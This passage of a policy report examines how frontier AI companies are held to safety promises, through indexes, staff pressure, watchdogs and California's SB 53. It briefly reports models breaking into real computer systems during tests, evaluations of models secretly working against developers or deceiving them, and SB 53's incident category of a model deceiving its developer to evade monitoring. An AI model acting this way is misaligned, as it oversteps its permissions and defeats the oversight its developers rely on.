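Cases like these may be exceptions, so several organizations regularly score the whole industry. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness about their data, models and impact. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

Some of that drop comes from changes in the measurement. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, the team rewrote the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. It also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for last place with 14 points each. Companies that were in both editions fell too, Meta by 29 points, OpenAI by 14 and Anthropic by 5, but the stricter standards also applied to them. Some companies stopped publishing facts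 they had once disclosed, which is better evidence of a real decline. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for its computing power and energy use in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggested that large companies want to avoid a low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. If they are right, an index can push companies out of the bottom places without making the leaders much more open.

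The transparency index comes from academics at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and other universities who argue for more openness. Two of them, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the White House study, so the two sets of scores are not fully independent. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finished scoring.

A second index has a more openly political purpose. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes the grades to create "reputational pressure" on companies. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), released in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

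The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. They also judged that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were more reassuring in public than their commercial conduct justified.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pause pledges depends much less on the panel's opinions, since anyone can compare the old and new frameworks. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. That could explain poor marks for built-in safeguards, but not missing documents. Mistral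 and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one and found that Z.ai had published none.

A third review comes from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found in 2016. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined what 13 organizations publish about the effects of their models in use. It found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI but still cannot learn how common harms and serious incidents are. This agrees with the harsher reviews on the point most relevant here, and Partnership on AI has less reason to exaggerate the problem because it is closer to the industry.

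### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic had previously described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause, although Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it could not make a strong case to others that the danger had arrived. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the stronger safeguards were also more than any company could achieve alone. The research institute RAND had judged that protecting weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

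The central argument in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that, because the total risk from AI depends on all developers, the world could end up less safe if a careful developer paused while others carried on than if it had continued. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier and to influence the rest. An unconditional promise to pause could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce. This argument assumes that rivals would not slow down in response, and that the benefits of the company's research and influence outweigh the risk its own models add. Anthropic conceded that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

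Anthropic replaced the old pledge with conditional ones. If it clearly leads in developing a model that could do the work of large research teams, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match them. Both promises depend on knowing what rivals are doing, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know. A law that made every developer disclose its safeguards would make such promises much easier to keep and to check.

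Whether Anthropic had misled people is a separate question. It announced the change openly and explained it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He also admitted that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, points out that the escape clause was in a footnote and faults Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the pledge was firm. Williams and Freund still preferred an honest revision to a promise the company would not keep.

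The old pledge may even have made Anthropic less candid. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. In the concealment model, a promise to stop when a test finds danger adds the loss from stopping to D, the loss from disclosing the result. Without the promise, a company can admit to a dangerous capability and keep selling, so it has less to lose by being candid, but the admission also achieves less. Williams and Freund doubted that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would alarm the public or regulators as much as a pause would.

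Nine months later, on November 30, 2026, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed principles for legislation. The announced pause concerned general release, whereas the old pledge had also covered training. It still counts against the view that competition makes restraint by one company impossible. Anthropic had said only that it could not promise in advance to pause, and since April its policy had stated that it might pause in other circumstances. The lack of a promise matters considerably to outsiders, because they cannot plan around restraint that the company may or may not choose.

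The retreat also fits the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies restrain themselves to head off a law. Strict federal rules looked less likely in 2026 than in 2023, and Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory climate. But its AI models had also come much closer to the thresholds, which made the promise harder to keep, and it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed to the retreat.

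### What voluntary promises achieved

The strongest argument for voluntary promises is their speed. The first companies signed the White House commitments about two and a half years before SB 53 took effect, and without those commitments there would have been very little to check companies against in the meantime.

Voluntary promises are also easy to correct. Anthropic's first policy required a round of testing every three months. The company found that this pushed its staff to run tests often instead of improving them, and in 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. A legislature might have taken years to fix such a mistake. But because the policy was voluntary, Anthropic could also drop its promise to pause.

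Voluntary commitments have led companies to publish information that no law required. After researchers asked companies to submit reports for the 2024 transparency index, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of its 100 indicators. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals with target dates, and a risk report every three to six months that covers some models it uses only internally. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals in October, ahead of a January 2027 target, with an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic itself set that goal and judged that it had been met. Its policy provides for outside experts to review the risk reports but requires this only in limited cases.

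Some people who spoke to Transformer in 2024 valued the commitments as prototypes that policymakers could watch in action, and the commitments have served that purpose well. California, New York and the European Union all built rules around the safety frameworks that companies had first written for themselves. Legislators could require a document that the industry already knew how to produce.

But a company has reason to promise less once a law penalizes it for breaking its own framework. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher judged this document much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which the law does not require it to follow.

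## Pressure from staff, watchdogs, journalists and the public, 2024 to 2026

Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no American law was designed to hold frontier developers to their safety promises, so any penalty had to come from employees, journalists, campaigners, customers or voters. Employees are the best placed because they see test results and internal arguments that everyone else has to guess at. The first big case was about whether employees were free to talk.

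### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it for the rest of their lives. Kelsey Piper of Vox described the terms on May 17, 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed violated it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. In the concealment model, such a contract lowers q, the chance that a hidden fact comes out, because the people most likely to reveal it risk losing their shares.

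Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would not do so, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". Vox then published leaked company documents. Business Insider reported that one of them, dated April 10, 2023, carried Altman's signature and gave the company sweeping power over employees' shares. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* said this suggested that he had known. The signature proves that he could have known, but not that he did, since executives often sign documents they have not read closely.

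On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released most of them from the ban on disparaging the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The change appears to have lasted, as former staff have often criticized the company openly since then. It was also easy to make, because OpenAI gave up a power it said it had never used, and former employees could check whether they had received the message.

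### The right to warn

In June 2024 a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account. They said ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal activity, and much of what worried them was legal.

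The signatories asked companies to do four things: stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI told Fox Business that it agreed with the letter's call for government involvement (*OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*). That committed OpenAI to little, because the four requests were addressed to companies. OpenAI had formed a Safety and Security Committee the week before, but VentureBeat noted that many of its members already sat on the company's board, so it was hardly the independent channel the signatories wanted.

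The letter had more effect on politicians. In 2024 Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, cited it and the exit agreements in a letter to Altman. That September Saunders (2024), a signatory who had resigned from OpenAI, told a Senate committee that he had lost faith in AI companies to make responsible decisions on their own. He asked for an independent oversight body and mandatory transparency. Employees got some of the protection they had asked for, but only because California wrote it into SB 53, more than a year after their letter.

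### A thousand signatures and one resignation

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest staff statement so far, warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that process, but asked nothing of the companies. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported the statement's launch on July 28, 2026, with signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the number of signatories later rose to 1,171.

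Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the employees' call for the US government to control AI development, according to iFeng's *上千名员工呼吁美国政府控制AI发展 OpenAI CEO奥特曼表态* (2026), and both companies publicly welcomed the idea. Altman said that the industry might need to control its pace, but in a way that didn't look like regulatory capture or collusion. It is doubtful that a statement puts any pressure on a company whose head has signed it. The statement showed that many insiders were worried, but it contained no request for a test result or a document.

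Six weeks later, on September 8, a single employee got far more attention. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged the risks and admitted that it had no clear plan for controlling superintelligent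 AI.

Other companies reacted within days. Altman told an all-staff meeting that week that OpenAI might slow its frontier development and that he hoped rivals would follow, according to Sina's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, observed that such calls from company heads increased public attention further. On September 12, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

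Coxon's resignation was only one of the causes. Over the summer, news had come out that models from both companies had broken into real computer systems during tests, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects Altman's promise with one of those attacks. Still, the promise concerned verification, where voluntary honesty is weakest, and it was made without a law requiring it.

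### What became of employee-like access

On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations. Apollo Research would examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire would study models' internal workings during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI tests for traits such as deception.

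The assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records that outsiders normally can't. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

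Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI remove confidential information from a report but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. The terms are stricter about what staff tell Apollo in conversation. Apollo can publish an engineer's claim that a team skipped a test, for example, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

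Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord, without mentioning Altman's promise. If OpenAI created the programme to meet those commitments, public pressure deserves only part of the credit.

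After the promise but before the programme, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated one of the summer's break-ins. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. The company also described a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

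In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave the company's oversight bodies a different account. They wrote that working with outside experts was part of their jobs, that they had followed the rules in place at the time, and that they had not leaked a story to the press. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email because IT had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. They asked OpenAI to honour the promise of embedded auditors and to spell out how employees may work with outsiders.

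Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from the two sides' statements. Even if OpenAI was entirely right about the three researchers, colleagues who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably talk less. OpenAI gave up its exit agreements in 2024, but fear of dismissal can lower q just as a contract can.

### Google's missing model card

Pressure on Google built more slowly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and called it better than its rivals by "meaningful margins", but published no safety results. On April 3 its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow once the model was ready for full launch. By then hundreds of millions of people could use it for free. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the missing card appeared to break promises Google had made to the White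 House and at the Seoul summit.

Google published a short model card a week later and added 17 pages of detailed results on April 28. The press may have sped up publication, but Google had already said a card was coming. The longer document mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, although Google had promised in Seoul to explain any role governments and other outsiders played in its assessments.

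The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, took up that omission. Its *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* sets out the dates and announces a June 30 protest, with more than 100 people expected. The group's volunteers also wrote to their members of parliament. On August 29 the group published its *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind and signed by 63 parliamentarians from across the UK. They asked Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when.

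*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google said it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. Google gave TIME more detail. It named three outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and said it had given the model to the British institute only after the public release. Google had refused to answer the question about government testing in April. It took journalists, protesters and 63 politicians five months to obtain this one unflattering fact, which the company had promised to publish anyway.

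OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool that February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card, but it received no such letter. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that the group focused on Google because DeepMind was nearby, in London. Campaigners have little money and few staff, so which company they press to keep its promises may depend on where they live.

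Google did better with its next major model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) came out in November, the month of the model's release, and Google described it as more informative than earlier cards. A separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered severe risks. However, Mowshowitz complained that Google still did not name the outside testers, although the parliamentarians had asked it to. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and the Midas Project both noticed that Google released an upgraded Deep Think mode in February 2026 without new safety results.

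The campaign may not have caused the improvement in November. Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 in September, and Google knew that California law would soon require it to publish such documents.

### A one-person watchdog and a subpoena

The Midas Project, which questioned Google about Deep Think, monitors AI companies for broken or weakened promises. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, was its only employee when Field (2025) wrote about the group in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. He had produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed since its early days as a nonprofit. The group also runs a public dashboard, Watchtower, which records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them.

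This work takes patience more than secret information. Someone has to keep the old version of a policy, compare it with the new one, compare both with what the company releases, and ask the company to explain any mismatch. The result can be hard to interpret. After the coding model that exceeded xAI's own limit on lying, the company released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher notes came in just under the limit, at 49%. A watchdog cannot tell from published documents whether xAI made the model more honest or tuned it until it just passed the test.

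On August 19, 2025, a man came to Johnston's home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (NBC News, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company received subpoenas. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that earlier in August OpenAI had served two on Encode, an AI safety group that campaigned for SB 53, one for the organization and one for its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin called this intimidation.

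OpenAI said that the subpoenas were part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs the rival company xAI. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI wanted to find out whether competitors were backing its critics, The Decoder reported. He added that Encode had sided with Musk early on and that it is normal for a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #15* that the company asked for Encode's communications with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, and that Calvin replied that there were none.

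Kwon's explanation is reasonable for Encode, which had joined the argument in court, but much less convincing for the Midas Project. Johnston said his group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and had described xAI as worse than OpenAI. He also said insurers had since refused to cover the group because of the news about the subpoena. Whatever OpenAI intended, the Midas Project kept publishing. But a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can impose legal costs on a tiny organization far more easily than the reverse. Months later, the Chronicle of Philanthropy found nonprofit leaders still uneasy about the subpoenas.

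### Protesters and customers

Some protesters have gone further than marches. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to say publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if its rivals agreed to stop too. Neither company changed its plans. A year later, industry leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown, similar to what Trazzi had wanted, but so much else had happened by then that the hunger strikes probably deserve little credit.

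The boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 had a more measurable effect. After OpenAI agreed to supply its models to the US Defense Department, campaigners urged people to cancel their subscriptions. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, found that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day. Within days OpenAI added clearer wording against domestic surveillance to the contract. A one-day jump is weak evidence of how many customers stayed away, and the boycott was about how the military might use AI, not about hidden test results. Customers also had a specific text to object to, and a boycott is harder to organize over an evaluation that nobody outside the company knows about.

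### Broad worry and specific questions

Large majorities of Americans are now worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8% said too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

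Neither result shows what safety information companies should publish. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may have no view on whether a system card should name its outside testers. The political response to Coxon's posts was similarly broad. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Huamani. The precise demands came from employees and small campaign groups who knew what was missing. They asked for anonymous reporting channels, dated safety reports or auditors with access to staff.

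Widespread public worry can make these demands harder to refuse. Safety researchers had wanted deeper access for outside evaluators well before September 2026, and OpenAI promised it when millions of people were paying attention. As in Maxwell and colleagues' model, a worried electorate also makes strict legislation more likely, which gives companies a reason to offer concessions first. But few voters will read the terms of an assessor's contract two months later, so a company that quietly narrows its promise will again face pressure mainly from specialists.

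### Faster statements than changes in conduct

| What set off the pressure | What the company said | What it did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vox's report on exit agreements | Altman apologized the next day | Released most former staff from the ban | 6 days |
| Release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card | The release was experimental | Published a short card, then detailed results | 22 and 34 days |
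| Coxon's resignation, after the summer's break-ins | Altman promised employee-like access within 4 days | Admitted four assessors on narrower terms | 69 days |

The companies responded quickly in all three cases. OpenAI changed its conduct fastest and most completely over the exit agreements, where the change required little of it and the staff it needed to keep had a financial stake in the outcome. Giving outsiders access is riskier, because it exposes commercial secrets and may produce bad news, and OpenAI gave less access than Altman had promised. Google published the documents it owed but was slower to disclose the detail showing that a government tester had received the model late.

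Each case also began with something outsiders could see or an insider leaked. Outsiders can tell when a model card is missing, but not when a published card omits the worst of 40 test results, so public pressure does little against selective reporting unless an employee speaks up. Public pressure is probably also weaker against companies most people have never heard of. Mistral and Z.ai, which missed the Seoul deadline, sell mainly to businesses and software developers, so they have less to fear from a consumer boycott than OpenAI does.

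Public anger can make companies less honest if people direct it at those that disclose bad news as well as those that hide it. In the concealment model's example with a small fine, extra anger, counted as a loss of 50, made companies more likely to disclose because people directed it only at those that hid bad news. If people instead direct it at every company with bad news, a company that discloses loses 150 rather than 100. Hiding is then the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is below 74.6%, up from 66.2%, so more companies will keep quiet.

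Anthropic has some reason to fear the second kind of anger. Two months after it ranked first in the AI Safety Index, it was in the headlines for gambling with people's lives, while the three companies that had failed the index got much less attention. This is partly chance, since Coxon worked at Anthropic but accused OpenAI as well. It may also be because Anthropic hires people who worry about catastrophe and are willing to resign over it. A rival that hired no such people would have fewer embarrassing resignations, and the public would know less about its models.

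## From a vetoed bill to the first disclosure laws, 2024 to 2026

Unlike public pressure, a law can bind every large developer, even one that is little known or has loyal staff. California's legislators first tried to enact such a law in 2024, with a bill that would have required much more than disclosure.

### The bill Newsom rejected

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send the state attorney general their plans for preventing catastrophes and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

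The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and required yearly outside audits from 2026. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. A company that published every alarming test result could still have broken the law by releasing the model.

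*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reported that OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill. Google and Meta also opposed it, and CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, said it "would have stifled AI innovation". Its supporters included Elon Musk and three advocacy groups, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which issued a joint statement on the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). After winning amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

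Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

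Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year later, even though it also covers only large models, which was his first objection to the vetoed bill. It keeps the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The main difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to the veto than the danger from small models. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that by September 2026, after AI models had broken into real computer systems, Newsom was ordering new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

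### An expert report and a second bill

In the month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to lead a report on how California should govern AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill.

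The California Frontier AI Working Group called its approach "trust but verify": companies know the most about their models, so the state should make them publish what they know and let others check it. Its report recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. The report also called outside risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

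A later Carnegie study explains the reasoning behind this approach. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a solution because it produces evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. That is a good reason to start with disclosure if the evidence is reliable, but companies will supply most of it themselves.

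In July 2025 Wiener rewrote his existing bill, SB 53, to add disclosure duties for frontier developers and stronger whistleblower protection, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). An analysis for the California Legislature lists the bill's sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, so two of the three groups behind the vetoed bill also sponsored this one. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

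OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European code of practice. The final law contains a narrower version of this idea, which lets a state office accept compliance with equally strict federal rules on reporting incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The Center for AI Safety, which had backed SB 1047, called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

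### Who has to comply with SB 53

The text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the threshold in about 29 days. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers.

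| | Revenue of $500 million or less | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | None | $1 million per violation |

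An independent start-up that spends billions of dollars on training but has little revenue therefore counts as small. If it lies about the danger of its model, it breaks the law but cannot be fined under it. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but the legislature decides.

### What large developers have to publish

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the security of model weights, and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. The law does not set the thresholds or a minimum standard for the safeguards. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and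 its reasons within 30 days.

A company must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when it releases each new model. In the report, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Under this rule, Google could not have published its Gemini 2.5 Pro card after the model unless an exemption applied. The law exempts releases that are mainly for evaluation, and Google might have argued that its "experimental" release qualified, but that would be hard to defend for a free public product.

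The same duty applies to a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. However, the framework has to explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial, so each company helps define its own duty to report. The outcome of a dispute like the one over Google's upgrade of Deep Think could depend on that definition.

The ban on false or misleading statements has a good-faith exemption and covers only material statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It does not cover false claims about lesser dangers, such as how often a model gives wrong medical advice, although general consumer law may still apply.

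Companies may black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They then have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know that something was removed, but this doesn't help with information that the company never put in the document, such as a bad result left out of the summary.

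### Four kinds of incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these four events:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

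The developer has to report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also send in reports, but the office does not have to review them.

Under SB 53's definition, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the company would not have to report the theft until somebody got hurt. A model that breaks into another company's network will also usually fall outside the definition, unless it deceived its developer or the damage was enormous. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in that summer, and that Wiener considered this a mistake.

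The public won't see the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature a yearly report containing only anonymised, combined information, which might show how many incidents there were but not which companies had them. Companies also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

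Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report incidents, but customers and journalists cannot put pressure on an AI company over an incident if they don't know which company was involved. The Toxics Release Inventory, by contrast, named the polluters.

### Which employees the law protects

SB 53 gives a small group of staff some of the wider whistleblower protection that AI employees asked for in their 2024 letter. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law, and they may report violations of SB 53 itself.

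A company may not punish employees for such a disclosure or make them sign a contract that prevents it. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must meet the demanding standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any the report accuses.

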